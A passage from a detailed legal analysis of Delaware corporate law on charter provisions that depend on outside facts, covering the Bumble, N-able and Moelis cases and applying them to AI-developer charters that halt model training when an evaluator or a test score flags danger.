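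The cap affected only one stockholder, the bankrupt railroad Penn Central, which owned 9,551 of the 35,000 shares. *Baker v. Providence & Worcester Company* (Quillen, 1976) gives Penn Central 485 votes, about 3% of the voting power for more than a quarter of the stock. That figure treats the cap as a limit on the shares counted. A quarter of 35,000 is 8,750, so Penn Central had 50 votes for its first 50 shares and 435 for the other 8,700, at one vote per 20 shares. *Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (Laster, 2023) describes the cap as a limit on the number of votes. On that reading Penn Central would have had 525 votes, because the scale alone kept it far below 8,750. The 40-vote difference did not affect the case, but it could have mattered in a close election. A worked example in the charter would have settled which reading was correct.

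The formula also gave stockholders a reason to split their holdings. A single owner of 1,050 shares had 100 votes, while 21 owners of 50 shares each had 1,050 votes in total. Penn Central suggested in its complaint that many stockholders did hold large interests in small blocks. The 2002 charter of a bank's parent company, described in an opinion published by the Delaware Courts, denies any vote on shares above 10% of the common stock. It defines ownership using terms such as "affiliate" so that related holders count together. Any outside fact that a company or investor can rearrange on paper needs this kind of definition. The size of an AI training run is one example, because a developer could divide the run into several smaller ones.

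Quillen held the railroad's scale invalid because he thought all shares of a class must have the same voting rights. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker*, where Herrmann (1977) reasoned that the scale limited the stockholder's personal right to vote and did not change the voting power of the stock itself. If Penn Central sold some of its shares to people with small holdings, those shares would carry full votes again. Herrmann relied mainly on section 212(a), since section 151(a) did not yet mention outside facts.

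**Length of ownership.** In 1986 Cincinnati Milacron, a machine-tool manufacturer, gave every existing share ten votes. When a stockholder sold a share, it dropped to one vote until the new owner had held it for 36 months in a row. A holder of 1,000 shares who sold 400 would keep 6,000 votes, and the buyer would have 400 at first and 4,000 after holding the shares for three years.

The founding family and the employee benefit plans together controlled more than half of the votes, and the formula strengthened their position even though it applied to everyone. If they owned 500,000 of a million shares and never sold, while all the other shares changed hands, they would have 5 million votes to everyone else's 500,000, or about 91% of the voting power. Milacron told its stockholders before the vote that the people approving the plan might later lack the votes to repeal it.

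In 1987, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim that the plan unlawfully created different voting rights within one class. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the plan in *Williams v. Geier* (Veasey, 1996), mainly because a board with an independent majority had recommended it and fully informed stockholders had approved it. The decision is therefore better evidence for the value of a proper amendment process than for any particular formula.

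**Identity of the holder.** Bumble, the dating-app company, went public in 2021 with a charter that gave each Class A share one vote, or ten votes if a "Principal Stockholder" owned it. The charter took the term's meaning from a separate, publicly disclosed stockholders agreement, which defined it as any party except the company. In practice, that meant the founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, and the private equity firm Blackstone.

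Herd and Blackstone also held much of their investment as units in a partnership that owned the business. Bumble issued each of them a single Class B share to carry the votes for those units. The charter calculated the number of votes in three steps:

1. Take the number of units in the partnership's records. Herd had 25,000,817.
2. Multiply by the exchange rate between units and Class A shares, which was one.
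3. Multiply by ten if the holder is a Principal Stockholder.

Herd's one Class B share therefore carried 250,008,170 votes. Blackstone had 34,356,242 units, so its share carried 343,562,420 votes. Counting their Class A rights, the two held 92.2% of the company's voting power.

Other outside facts could end the extra votes. They stop seven years after the public offering, or sooner if the Principal Stockholders' combined stake falls below 7.5% of the equity. Herd also loses hers if she is neither an employee nor a director. If her number of units and the exchange rate were unchanged, her Class B share would then carry 25,000,817 votes.

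A Class A stockholder argued that the charter had created two classes of stock under one name. The stockholder said that in the two earlier cases anyone could get the better voting rights by owning fewer shares or waiting three years, but under this charter nobody could become a Principal Stockholder unless the insiders agreed.

Laster upheld the clause because section 151(a) requires the same formula for every share in a class, not the same result. Bumble's formula applied to every Class A share, and the owner's identity was a fact people could find outside the charter. The older voting formulas also needed that information, since nobody can count a person's shares or years of ownership without knowing who the owner is. He thought Herrmann's distinction between a stockholder's rights and the stock's powers made no sense for a charter provision, although he agreed with the result.

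Laster added that nothing in section 151(a) prohibits a closed group, so a charter could give ten votes a share to three named people and one vote a share to everyone else. He also accepted that the insiders could add someone to the group by making them a party to the agreement, because an outside fact can be an action by any person, including the company. In the N-able case, he explained that Bumble's charter used the agreement only to identify its parties and did not adopt its other terms.

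This reasoning would help the safety trust. Suppose the trust owns 10 million of an AI developer's 100 million shares, and the charter gives each of its shares ten votes once the trigger occurs. The trust's share of the votes would rise from 10% to about 53% (100 million of 190 million) without the company issuing new stock. But Laster decided only that Bumble's clause was lawful under the DGCL. Delaware courts also ask whether a company has used a lawful power fairly, and he left open whether voting rights based on identity could fail that test.

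## Why a charter may use an outside fact but not import an outside agreement

Bumble's charter used a private agreement only to identify the agreement's parties, but N-able wanted to make rules in a private agreement part of its charter by referring to the agreement. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. On July 25, 2024, Laster held in the N-able case that section 102(d) does not allow it, and noted that no earlier case had decided the question. The ruling matters to an AI developer that keeps its detailed safety rules in a separate document and wants to enforce them through its charter.

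### N-able's charter and the stockholders agreement

When SolarWinds spun off N-able, its stockholders received one N-able share for every two SolarWinds shares they owned. According to the later complaint, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo together held about 62% of N-able. Before the spinoff the two firms had rewritten N-able's charter and bylaws and signed a stockholders agreement with the company. Besides the approval rights over major decisions, the agreement gave them extensive control over who sat on the board:

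- Each firm could nominate three directors while it owned at least 20% of the common stock, two while it owned at least 10%, and one while it owned at least 5%. On a board of eight, the firms could fill six places on the company's slate with 20% each, or four with 10% each.
- The board had to recommend those nominees to the stockholders.
- If a seat that belonged to one of the firms became vacant, the board had to appoint that firm's choice.
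- Each firm was entitled to a seat on every board committee, with exceptions for some special committees.

Three of the charter's provisions, on the size of the board, vacancies and the removal of directors, were "subject to" rights granted under the stockholders agreement, but the charter did not set out those rights. The vacancy provision let only the board fill an empty seat. If a Silver Lake nominee resigned, someone reading the charter would learn that the remaining directors choose a replacement and that some agreement might affect the choice. They would have to read the agreement to learn that the directors had to appoint whoever Silver Lake named.

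Brian Seavitt, who had bought N-able shares in May 2022, sued in March 2023. He argued that section 141(a) allowed such restrictions on the board only if they were in the charter. The company replied that the words "subject to" had brought them into the charter, and that section 102(d) permitted this because it lets nearly all charter terms depend on outside facts.

Laster called the references "nullities", meaning they had no legal effect. The agreement then had to be valid as a contract without the charter's support. Most of it, including the rule on vacancies, was invalid under the law at the time, but the firms kept their right to nominate directors.

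### The difference between a fact and a provision

The DGCL repeatedly lets terms depend on "facts ascertainable" outside a document, but it never mentions "provisions ascertainable". Laster took both definitions from Black's Law Dictionary. A fact is something that actually exists, or an event or circumstance as distinct from its legal effect or interpretation. A provision is a clause in a statute, contract or other legal instrument. The examples in section 102(d), such as an event or a person's determination, fit the definition of a fact. He concluded that outside facts are "specific inputs" to rules that the charter itself contains.

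He found support in the law on preferred stock, under which a board cannot announce a new series and refer investors to a private document for its terms.

N-able's reading had some basis in the text too. Section 102(d) does not limit facts to its own examples, and a signed contract exists as surely as a market price does. Signing one is also an "action by any person". The dictionary definition also creates a difficulty, because it separates an event from its legal effect. Whether a payment breaches a contract concerns its legal effect, yet the Delaware Supreme Court accepted such a breach as an outside fact in *Bicoastal*.

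The legislature's own language also counts against Laster's view. The official synopsis of the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 313* (2024), which created section 122(18), predates his decision by two months. It mentions contract provisions "referenced as a fact ascertainable in" the charter, which suggests that its drafters thought a charter could refer to contract terms under section 102(d). It also describes disclosure schedules, the lists of exceptions that accompany a merger agreement, as "extrinsic facts incorporated by reference". According to the synopsis, what stockholders receive in a merger can depend on documents that their representative signs later. Laster quoted the synopsis on a different point but did not discuss these passages.

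These examples don't settle the matter, because a synopsis is not part of the statute and the phrase about charters may only mean that a charter can state a limit whose operation depends on something in a contract. The other two examples concern merger agreements, which do not have to be public. Still, the examples make it hard to say that the word "facts" alone rules out N-able's method. Laster's reading is reasonable, but it also depends on his policy arguments.

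### What people can learn from the public filing

If a charter could import a private agreement, the public filing would be incomplete, which would defeat the purpose of requiring it.

N-able replied that people could get the agreement anyway. Listed companies must file important contracts under federal securities law, and a stockholder of any Delaware company can demand records under section 220. Laster pointed out that private companies have no duty to publish their governance agreements, so a stockholder would have to suspect that an agreement existed, demand a copy, perhaps sue for it, and then keep asking in case the parties had changed it.

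The first of those steps is fairly easy, since a charter that mentions an agreement reveals that the agreement exists. The rest of his answer is convincing. Section 220 also doesn't help a lender or customer who owns no stock. N-able's reply works fairly well for a listed company like N-able, but section 102(d) has to mean the same thing for listed and private companies.

Public notice cannot fully explain the difference between facts and provisions, though, because an outside fact can also be confidential. In the earlier example, a board grows from seven directors to eight when audited revenue passes $500 million. If the company is private, someone who has read the charter but not the accounts doesn't know which number applies, but does know that it must be one of the two. N-able's vacancy provision did not let a reader list the possibilities without seeing the agreement.

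### Changing the charter without a stockholder vote

Laster's best argument is that if a charter incorporates a contract, the parties to the contract can change the charter by changing the contract. The other stockholders lose their vote, the state receives no filing, and in a private company nobody else need find out. Laster cited earlier rulings that companies must follow section 242's amendment procedure precisely and cannot alter it in their charters.

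The risk was real, because the parties to N-able's agreement had already amended it in December 2021, five months after the spinoff, changing both the firms' nomination rights and their approval rights. Suppose an imported agreement lets an investor choose two directors, and the investor and the company later want to change the number to four. The two of them could do so by signing an amendment, whereas if the number were in the charter itself, the change would need the approval of a majority of the outstanding shares.

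The opinion records no direct reply from N-able on this point. One possible answer is that a charter could import an agreement as it stood on a named date, so that later changes would have no effect. That would protect the stockholders' vote, but it would not help someone who could see only the public filing, and Laster's definition of a fact would still exclude the agreement's terms. A company willing to freeze the text might as well copy it into the charter, which would remove the problem.

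The argument needs a limit, because outsiders can also change how a valid charter provision operates. Bumble's insiders could add someone to the ten-vote group, and Bicoastal and its lender could renegotiate their loan. But in both cases the charter already contained every possible result, and the outsiders could affect only which one applied. Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, however, could have added restrictions that N-able's charter never mentioned. A charter may therefore let outsiders decide whether one of its rules applies, but not let them write the rule. This test is more useful than the dictionary.

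### The comparison with legislation

Laster also made a constitutional argument, based on his comparison of a charter to a statute. Delaware's legislature cannot give its lawmaking power to anyone else, but it can set a policy and let an official find the facts to which the policy applies, as the state's justices explained in a 1962 opinion. For example, it could close a beach whenever a health officer finds bacteria above a stated level, but it could not enact whatever beach rules the local hotels agree on. Laster reasoned that because a statute cannot incorporate a private contract, a charter cannot either.

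N-able offered two counterexamples. Delaware's Limited Liability Company Act gives effect to the private agreements that govern LLCs, and another statute lets the Delaware Prosperity Partnership, a nonprofit development agency, work out the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Laster answered that neither the agreements nor the policy become part of the statute. He compared an LLC agreement to a corporation's charter and bylaws, which the DGCL authorizes but does not incorporate.

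That answer deals with the two examples, but the comparison to legislative delegation is doubtful. Private founders write charters, and Laster described a charter as partly a contract between the corporation and its stockholders. Limits on what a legislature may delegate do not obviously apply to a document like that, especially since section 141(a) lets a charter give the board's powers to other people. This is the weakest of his arguments, and the decision would stand without it.

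### How Laster read *Bumble* and *Bicoastal*

N-able cited both cases to show that a charter can rely on a private agreement. *Bumble* was easy to distinguish because its charter contained the whole voting formula. N-able's charter made its provisions "subject to" the agreement but did not explain what that would mean in practice.

Laster conceded that *Bicoastal* was a stronger precedent for the company, and he had to follow it because it was a Delaware Supreme Court decision. He read the ban on redemptions that would breach another contract as depending on a yes-or-no question, whether a redemption would cause a breach. The charter itself stated what would happen if the answer was yes, so the company's contracts did not become part of it.

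This is a fair account of *Bicoastal*, but a yes-or-no input can't be the whole test, because a drafter can rewrite almost any rule in that form. N-able's charter could have said:

> The board shall fill each vacancy but shall not appoint anyone whose appointment would breach a contract between the corporation and a stockholder.

Like the provision in *Bicoastal*, the clause names one act and depends on whether there is a breach. If the agreement's vacancy rule were enforceable, appointing anyone except Silver Lake's choice would be a breach, so the clause would have much the same effect as the reference Laster rejected. A court could still distinguish the clause from the *Bicoastal* provision, which restricted one kind of payment on one series of stock, because the clause would let a private contract determine who runs the company. This would be one of the "close questions" that Laster admitted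 the distinction between facts and provisions can involve.

Practitioners have read the decision as leaving ordinary references unaffected. Jenkins (2024), in *What are “Facts Ascertainable” Outside of a Corporate Charter?*, cites a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss saying that a charter can still use a private agreement for limited facts, such as who the parties are or whether someone has breached it.

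### Three borderline clauses

Laster himself raised a hard case, *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* (2023), in which the bylaws took their definitions of "affiliate" and "associate" from federal securities law. He acknowledged that the bylaws had technically incorporated an outside standard that could change. But nobody in that case had objected, and the parties could not rewrite a government regulation whenever they liked. He compared the arrangement to section 394, which makes the DGCL and all its future amendments part of every Delaware charter.

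Under his own dictionary test, a definition in a regulation looks like a provision. It seems acceptable only because it is public and the company's insiders do not control it, which suggests that his policy reasons matter more than the dictionary. Stark (2024), in *Corporate Charters May Not Incorporate Substantive Provisions of Other Agreements by Reference*, reads the decision as leaving open whether a charter can incorporate such a definition. That caution is sensible because stockholders get no vote when an agency revises its definition, so the problem with section 242 is smaller but remains. A charter could avoid the doubt by copying the definition, but the copy would not change when the regulation did.

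A number in a company policy is harder:

> The corporation shall not borrow more than the limit stated in its treasury policy.

If a board policy sets the limit at $200 million, that number looks like a specific input, and the board's decision to adopt it is an action by the corporation, which counts as a fact under section 102(d). Bumble's charter also relied on outside numbers, including the units in a partnership's records. But here the number is most of the rule. The board could raise it to $2 billion at one meeting, and outsiders might never see the policy.

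The clause may well be valid if a court treats the limit as a decision the charter leaves to the board, but it would not restrain the board much. A better version would require the board to set a limit every year of no more than $300 million. Anyone who read the charter would then know the most the company could borrow, and the board could not raise that ceiling without a stockholder vote.

The third clause depends on a finding that someone broke the policy:

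> If the audit committee finds that the corporation has borrowed in breach of its treasury policy, the corporation shall pay no dividend on its common stock for the next twelve months.

This is the safest of the three because it closely resembles *Bicoastal*. The committee's finding is a yes-or-no input, and the charter states the consequence and how long it lasts. The policy's other rules, such as which officers can sign a loan, do not become charter rules. The board could still avoid the consequence by loosening the policy before it borrows. *Bicoastal* suggests this does not make the clause invalid, but a drafter who wants a firm limit on borrowing should put the limit in the charter.

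A clause that read only "the corporation shall comply with its treasury policy" would be much riskier. It would turn every rule in the policy, including rules the board had not yet written, into a charter obligation. A court that followed Laster would probably give the clause no effect. A stop clause that merely required compliance with a company safety policy would have the same defect.

### The decision's authority after *Moelis*

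The Delaware Supreme Court has never reviewed the N-able decision. Saxena White's *N-able, Inc*, a case summary from one of the firms that represented Seavitt, reports that the company chose not to appeal. No later ruling seems to apply or reject Laster's reading of section 102(d). For now, that reading is one trial judge's detailed interpretation, and the Supreme Court is free to disagree with it.

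The Supreme Court has since reversed *Moelis* and *Wagner*, two decisions on which Laster relied for his section 141(a) ruling. Both concerned agreements much like N-able's. The *Moelis* appeal depended on whether the disputed terms were void or only voidable, because a long delay can defeat a challenge to a voidable term but not to a void one.

According to *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, the justices asked whether the company could have reached the same arrangement by any lawful means. They decided it could have put the terms in its charter, so the terms were only voidable. The stockholder's claim arose when the company signed the agreement in 2014, but the stockholder sued almost nine years later, well past the usual three-year limit. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the justices also vacated the lower court's ruling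 that the terms were invalid.

*Wagner* ended the same way on May 7, 2026, when all five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court issued an order in *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* (2026). Ervine (2026) explains in *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* that the stockholder conceded her general challenge was too late. She tried to continue with a narrower claim about how the terms worked in practice, but her complaint did not allege that anyone had ever used the consent rights.

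These reversals weaken Laster's support for striking down N-able's contract, but they do not affect his reading of section 102(d). N-able probably could not have won by arguing that Seavitt sued too late, since the suit came about 20 months after the spinoff. *Moelis* is consistent with the N-able decision in one respect, because the justices assumed that a company can put such governance terms in its charter, and N-able's charter only mentioned them.

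After *Moelis*, "nullities" may be too strong a word, though. If N-able could lawfully have written the same terms into its charter in full, a future court might treat a defective reference as voidable and refuse to hear a late challenge to it. The justices were discussing contract terms, so it isn't clear they would apply the same reasoning to a charter.

### What section 122(18) allows by contract

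Most companies no longer need N-able's method. Section 122(18) now lets a company promise its current or prospective stockholders that it will not take a stated action, that it will get someone's approval first, or that it or other people will act in a stated way. The section also covers contracts that companies signed before it took effect, except in lawsuits already pending or finished by then. JD Supra's *Chancery Decision Provides Instructive Guidance on Referencing Private Agreements in Corporate Charters* concludes that the new law supersedes the result in N-able but that the ruling on section 102(d) is still instructive.

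To use the new power, the company must receive something in return, and the board must approve the minimum it will accept. According to the Delaware State Senate's synopsis, section 122(18) authorizes remedies against the company but not against its directors, who still owe their usual duties when they decide whether to sign a contract, perform it or break it. A charter can also deny the company the power to make such contracts.

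An AI developer could therefore sign a contract with a safety trust that owns some of its stock, promising not to train models above a stated size without the trust's approval. The contract could adopt an entire safety policy by reference, because section 102(d) governs only charters. But the developer and the trust could cancel the contract without asking the other stockholders, and a private developer would not have to publish it. To avoid those weaknesses, the developer would have to write the halt on training into the charter and leave only the fact that triggers it outside.

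## When a decision by a person or body counts as a fact

Section 102(d) counts "a determination or action by any person or body, including the corporation" as a fact, so a stop clause can depend on an expert's judgment of a model.

Suppose three experts study the same test results. Two conclude that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and one disagrees. A charter could deal with this danger in either of these ways:

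> The corporation shall stop training any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

> The corporation shall stop training any model if the designated evaluator states in a signed report that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

If the charter requires the company to stop when an evaluator reaches a certain conclusion about what the model can do, the outside fact is the evaluator's decision, whether or not it was right. A court only has to find out whether the evaluator signed a report with that conclusion, and the company has to stop even if most other experts disagree. If the charter does not mention an evaluator, the company and its critics can each hire experts and argue in court about what the model can do.

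A 1993 merger shows how a finding can take effect without being correct. Southwest, which owned 91.68% of MG Bancorporation, absorbed the company and hired an investment bank to value the remaining shares. According to *MG Bancorporation, Inc. v. Le Beau*, the bank arrived at $41 a share, and Southwest offered the minority holders that amount. Some of them rejected it and asked a court to value their shares, a right the DGCL gives stockholders in certain mergers. The bank's finding set the offer but did not prove that the shares were worth $41. The DGCL has no similar procedure for a safety finding, so a developer that wants a right of appeal would have to write one into its charter.

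### *Jackson v. Turnbull* and the legislature's response

Delaware courts used to object when directors let somebody else set a price. In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a board agreed to issue stock in exchange for a third party's shares and let an appraiser set the exchange ratio within upper and lower limits. The judge, Collins Seitz, held that the directors needed to have the final say. According to the Delaware opinion in *Moelis*, he objected that they had bound the company before seeing the appraisal.

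*Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994) applied the same reasoning to a merger. The agreement guaranteed minority stockholders a minimum cash price for their shares, but if a named investment bank valued the shares higher, they would receive that value instead.

Vice Chancellor Carolyn Berger held the arrangement invalid even though the bank could only make the minority better off. She wrote, in a passage Laster quoted in the N-able case, that the directors had "left the final decision as to any higher price to a third party". The DGCL gave that decision to the board, and guaranteeing a minimum price did not discharge the board's duty. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed her ruling the same year.

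The Delaware General Assembly responded with *Senate Bill No. 363*, the 1996 act that extended the definition of facts to merger agreements. The bank's valuation in *Jackson* would now count as a determination, and the agreement stated how the valuation would affect the price. Hamdani and Kastiel (2026), in *Courts, Legislation and Delaware Corporate Law*, mention two more recent, high-profile cases in which the legislature responded to a court decision.

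Some delegations remained unlawful after the 1996 change, as a dispute over Riblet, a small wire manufacturer, soon showed. David Bistricer and Nachum Stein controlled both Riblet and the company that was buying it. Ernest Nagy owned the other 15% of Riblet. The merger agreement of December 1999 provisionally gave stockholders 22.29 of the buyer's shares for each Riblet share. The buyer's board then had to get a valuation from an investment bank of its choice, after which the board "may adjust" the number.

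The bank recommended 20.3 shares, which would have cut Nagy's payment by about 9%. In November 2000, more than ten months after the merger closed, he learned that the buyer's board had decided to keep the original number.

In *Nagy v. Bistricer*, Strine held that the outside-fact rule did not help the defendants, even though the 1996 definition, read literally, covers what the buyer's board did, since choosing a number is a determination by a body. The board had discretion to set the price and was only loosely bound by the bank's advice. By agreeing to this arrangement, Riblet's directors had abandoned their own duty to decide on a fair price.

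The *Moelis* opinion calls *Nagy* a "virtual repeat" of *Jackson*, but they differ in a way that has mattered since 1996. In *Jackson* a formula turned the bank's valuation into a price, whereas in *Nagy* the valuation had no effect until the buyer decided how to respond. *Nagy* also involved a blatant conflict of interest, because the people who could lower the price were the ones paying it. A court might be more tolerant of a neutral body with the same discretion.

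### Finding a fact or choosing the consequence

The same difference matters in a charter. Compare these two provisions:

> If the evaluator finds that a model can copy itself to outside computers without human help, the corporation shall stop training that model for six months.

> If the evaluator finds that a model is dangerous, the corporation shall take whatever measures the evaluator directs.

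Section 102(d) covers the six-month halt because the evaluator answers a question about the model and the charter fixes what happens if the answer is yes. The open-ended provision lets the evaluator choose between a short pause, deleting the model and dismissing the head of research. Section 102(d) alone would not be enough for this provision, because the charter does not state what the evaluator's finding will do. The choices are management decisions, so the provision would need section 141(a)'s separate permission to give board powers to other people. It may well qualify for that permission, since Laster upheld the provision in N-able's charter that let two stockholders set the number of directors.

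Limits on a person's discretion do not turn a management decision into a finding of fact. In *Clarke Memorial College v. Monaghan Land Company* (1969), a board let two officers decide whether to sell all the company's assets, and on what terms, as long as the price met a minimum. The court held this invalid because the officers' idea of the company's best interest might differ from the board's.

The Delaware General Assembly drew a similar line in the rules on issuing stock with *Senate Bill No. 273* (2022). One subsection of section 152 lets a board delegate the power to issue stock, and a separate one lets the board's resolution depend on outside facts, including determinations. A board that delegates must fix a maximum number of shares, a time period and a minimum price, and none of these limits can depend on the delegate's own determination.

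For example, a board could let the chief executive sell up to one million shares this year at no less than 90% of the market price, but it could not set the minimum at whatever price the chief executive considers fair. Section 102(d) has no such restriction, but the 2022 rules are good evidence that the legislature distinguishes relying on someone's finding from giving that person power.

A yes-or-no finding can still take a decision away from the board, however, if it answers the wrong question. The *Moelis* opinion describes two contracts with this problem:

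- In *Bally's* (1997), a casino owner could not end a management contract without a lawyer's opinion that keeping it would violate the directors' duties.
- In *ACE* (1999), a merger agreement barred directors from talking to other potential buyers unless a lawyer advised that their duties required it.

Both lawyers had only to answer yes or no, and each contract fixed the consequence, but the question they were asked was what the board ought to do. The court let the challenge to the *Bally's* contract go ahead, and Strine found the *ACE* clause probably invalid. A halt that depended on whether an evaluator thought further training was "in the corporation's best interest" would raise the same problem. It is much safer to ask the evaluator what the model can do.

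These clauses were in contracts, and a charter can restrict the board more than a contract can. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a takeover defense that newly elected directors could not remove for six months. According to the *Moelis* opinion, the court relied on section 141(a) because Quickturn's charter did not limit the board's authority. A stop clause in a charter could therefore probably give an evaluator a veto over training, provided it granted the veto openly rather than describing it as a mere finding of fact.

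However, stockholders who lost money in a halt could sue an evaluator that directed the company's response. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code extends directors' liability shield to people who exercise board powers under a charter provision. This suggests that the legislature expected such people to owe duties like those of directors, since otherwise they would have little need for the shield. An evaluator that only reported its findings would have a much better defense and might be more willing to take the job.

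### A finding by the company's own board

A company's own finding can count as a fact under the words "including the corporation." A charter could require a halt if the board determines that a model is too dangerous to train. Directors could easily avoid that clause by never voting on the question, so the charter would also need to require a vote, for example before each training run above a stated size. It should name the board, because "the corporation" could also mean a committee or an officer acting for the company.

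Courts have upheld arrangements that depend on the judgment of someone with a personal stake. The chief executive in *Grimes v. Donald* had a contract that let him leave with benefits of up to $20 million if he determined in good faith that the board had "unreasonably interfered" with his management. William Allen, who decided the case in the Court of Chancery, called the term "ill-conceived" but did not think the board had given up its authority, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed. The contract's wording made the executive's good-faith conclusion the trigger, so the board could not avoid paying simply by showing that its interference had been reasonable. However, *Grimes* concerned money owed under a contract, and the courts did not apply the outside-fact rule.

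It is less clear how closely a court would examine a board's finding that a model is safe. Courts defer heavily to directors on financial questions. Under section 152(d), directors' judgment about the value a company receives for its stock is conclusive unless there was actual fraud. The ThoughtWorks dispute is a closer comparison for a charter trigger. Laster accepted the board's calculation of the funds legally available for redemption because the investors had not shown bad faith, unreliable methods, or an error so large that it amounted to fraud.

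A court could take a similar approach to a safety finding if the directors were well informed and had no conflict of interest. If they had a conflict, the court would examine the finding much more closely. In *Nagy*, Strine required Bistricer and Stein to prove that the merger was entirely fair because they stood to gain from a low price.

But these rules protect the company and its stockholders. Directors who own shares in an AI developer lose money in a halt just as other stockholders do, so a court might see no conflict of interest. The people a dangerous model might injure are mostly outsiders, who normally have no standing to sue over a director's duties. A board's own finding is therefore a valid trigger, but a weak one when safety conflicts with the share price.

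### A body that refuses to decide or no longer exists

A refusal to decide is not a determination. If an evaluator declines the work, the company can train under a charter that requires a halt only after an adverse finding, but not under one that forbids training without a favorable finding.

Section 102(d) does not mention refusals, but it does count "the occurrence of any event" as a fact. A missed deadline is an event, so a charter can attach a consequence to silence:

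> If the evaluator has not delivered its finding within 60 days after receiving access to a model, the corporation shall suspend training of that model until the evaluator delivers one.

The *Nagy* merger shows the problem a missing deadline can cause. The agreement gave the buyer 60 days to get its valuation but set no deadline for the final price. The valuation was dated July 21, 2000, nearly seven months after the agreement. Nagy had until February 2, 2000 to demand a court appraisal, so he had to decide without knowing what he would receive in the merger.

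Strine counted this against the directors, who owed Nagy fiduciary duties. An independent evaluator would normally owe the stockholders no such duties. A court might read a reasonable deadline into a charter that had none, but it could hardly force an evaluator to reach a conclusion if the evaluator had never agreed to do the work.

If the evaluator closes after making a finding, the finding has still occurred, so a halt that has already begun should continue for as long as the charter provides. It is harder to say who makes the next finding, because Section 102(d) has no procedure for replacing a body. If a government moved its AI testing institute into another department and renamed it, a court could reasonably treat the new office as the same body or its successor. A court would have much less basis for choosing a replacement for a private firm, particularly if several firms did similar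 work using different standards.

The company could try to amend its charter to name a replacement evaluator, but it would then be choosing one when it already knew which models it wanted to train. A charter avoids that problem if it names two or three successors in order or has an independent person appoint one. Such an appointment is itself an "action" on which section 102(d) lets a provision depend.

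### Two bodies that disagree

If one evaluator finds a model dangerous and another clears it, both determinations count as facts under Section 102(d). The section does not rank them, so the charter has to state whether the company must stop after one adverse finding or only when both evaluators find the model dangerous.

The choice can make a big difference. Suppose each evaluator recognizes a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly condemns a safe one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The results would be:

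| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either evaluator can trigger the halt | 96% | 19% |
| Both evaluators must agree | 64% | 1% |

In practice, evaluators often use similar tests and so make some of the same mistakes, which would narrow the gap between the two rules.

A charter could also send disagreements to a third person. In the Delaware case *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), six stockholders had agreed that their eight representatives on a board would vote as a block whenever seven of them agreed, and that an arbitrator would decide if seven could not agree. The Court of Chancery held this invalid because it kept directors from fulfilling their duty to use their own judgment. The Delaware Supreme Court later struck down the whole agreement on another ground.

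He objected to an agreement outside the charter that controlled how directors voted on management questions. A charter provision that let a third evaluator settle a factual disagreement between two others would have neither defect, so it should be valid, although the cases described here do not decide the point.

An evaluator can also disagree with its own earlier finding. If it reports a danger in March and withdraws the report in May, the March determination still happened. The withdrawal is a second event, and the charter has to state whether it ends the halt. Without such a provision, the company would argue that the evaluator's latest view should count, while a stockholder who wanted the halt to continue would argue that the charter required only one finding.

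### Bad faith and withheld evidence

Section 102(d) does not require a determination to be honest, careful or well informed. On the text alone, if a competitor bribes someone to make a finding, that finding is still a determination by a person.

Courts would probably go further, because when directors make the finding themselves, their duties of loyalty and good faith give a court grounds to intervene. A court can do so even if the decision did no obvious damage. In *Nagy*, the buyer's board kept the original exchange ratio, but Strine still ruled that Bistricer and Stein had breached their duties. He left the question of a remedy for later.

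A challenge to an outside evaluator's finding would need a different legal basis. A court could interpret "determination" to mean an honest one, or borrow the actual-fraud exception from section 152(d). It is uncertain whether the company would have to obey a suspect finding during the lawsuit. A charter can settle this by keeping the halt in force until a court sets the finding aside, but a dishonest evaluator could then delay the company for months.

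Withheld evidence is likely to be the more common problem. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model can break into hospital networks, but managers leave those results out of the file they give the evaluator, and the evaluator clears the model. A charter that requires a halt only after an adverse finding would not require one here.

Contract law generally does not let a party benefit from the failure of a condition if that party wrongfully caused the failure. Because Delaware courts treat charters partly as contracts, a judge could apply this rule against the company. But nobody could be sure what the evaluator would have concluded from the full results, so the judge might order a new evaluation instead of treating the halt as already in force.

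A drafter can avoid much of this difficulty by making permission to train depend on a second fact:

> The corporation shall not train a model above the stated size unless the evaluator has cleared it and the corporation has given the evaluator the results of every safety test it ran on that model.

Suppose the clause requires the company to give the evaluator all its results as well as obtain clearance. If missing results were discovered a year later, the company would have been in breach from the start, whatever the evaluator might have found. A court can check delivery of the results against the company's records because it is an ordinary event, unlike the clearance, which is a determination. An innocent mistake, such as one lost file, could also breach this requirement, so the drafter might allow a short period to correct omissions.

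### A test score that nobody has judged

A charter provision can depend on a numerical test score instead of a person's or body's determination. Section 102(d)'s definition of "facts" "includes, but is not limited to" events and determinations, and a score on an automated test is a fact in the ordinary sense. For example, a clause could require a halt if a model scores above 80 out of 100 on a named test of hacking skill. No one would have to decide then whether the score was dangerous, because the people who adopted the charter would have made that judgment when they chose the threshold.

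Relying on a test score instead of an evaluator's decision removes the problem of an evaluator that refuses to decide or acts in bad faith. But somebody still has to run the test, and the score can depend on how they run it. A model might score 64 on a single attempt and 85 with extra software and several tries. Both scores are real, and section 102(d) gives no reason to prefer either. A developer could also put off the test indefinitely, leaving no score.

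The charter could require a named body to run the test on a fixed schedule and certify the score. The certificate would be a determination, so the questions about silence, disagreement and bad faith would still arise, but about a much narrower issue. An evaluator that certifies a score has less room for judgment than one that decides whether a model is dangerous, and its mistakes are easier to prove because someone else can run the test again. But a model may be dangerous in a way the test does not measure, and that danger would not trigger a halt that depends only on the score.

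## What it means to state a fact's effect clearly and explicitly

Section 102(d) requires the outside fact to be "ascertainable", meaning that somebody must be able to establish it, and requires the charter to set out "clearly and explicitly" how the fact operates on the provision. A published test score is easily ascertainable, but it has no legal effect if the charter never states what must happen at a score of 85.

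### Two ways to fail

Suppose a company's founder has died and its charter contains this provision:

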